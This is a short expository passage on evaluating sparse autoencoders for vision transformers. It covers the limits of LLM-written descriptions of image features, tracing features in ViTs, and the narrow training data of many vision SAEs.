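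Images make some tests harder. An LLM can read the text that activates a language feature, but Chiaburu and colleagues first had to turn each square of a picture into words. A description such as "a bird's feathers with brown and white hues" loses most of what an early layer responds to, so a good curve detector could get a low score. Chiaburu and colleagues note that newer vision-language models could process the pictures directly. Controlled edits to pictures, like those to the birds, are also harder to make than changes to a sentence.

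Tracing a feature to its cause is difficult in any transformer, but in a ViT the cause can be anywhere in the image, not only at the same token or an earlier one.

Other weaknesses come from how researchers have trained vision SAEs. Korznikov and colleagues trained SAEs on 500 million tokens of varied web text, while many vision SAEs were trained only on ImageNet, and some only on images of birds, even though broader image collections have existed for years. Researchers can also compare a vision SAE with a partly random one, since this requires neither captions nor edited pictures.
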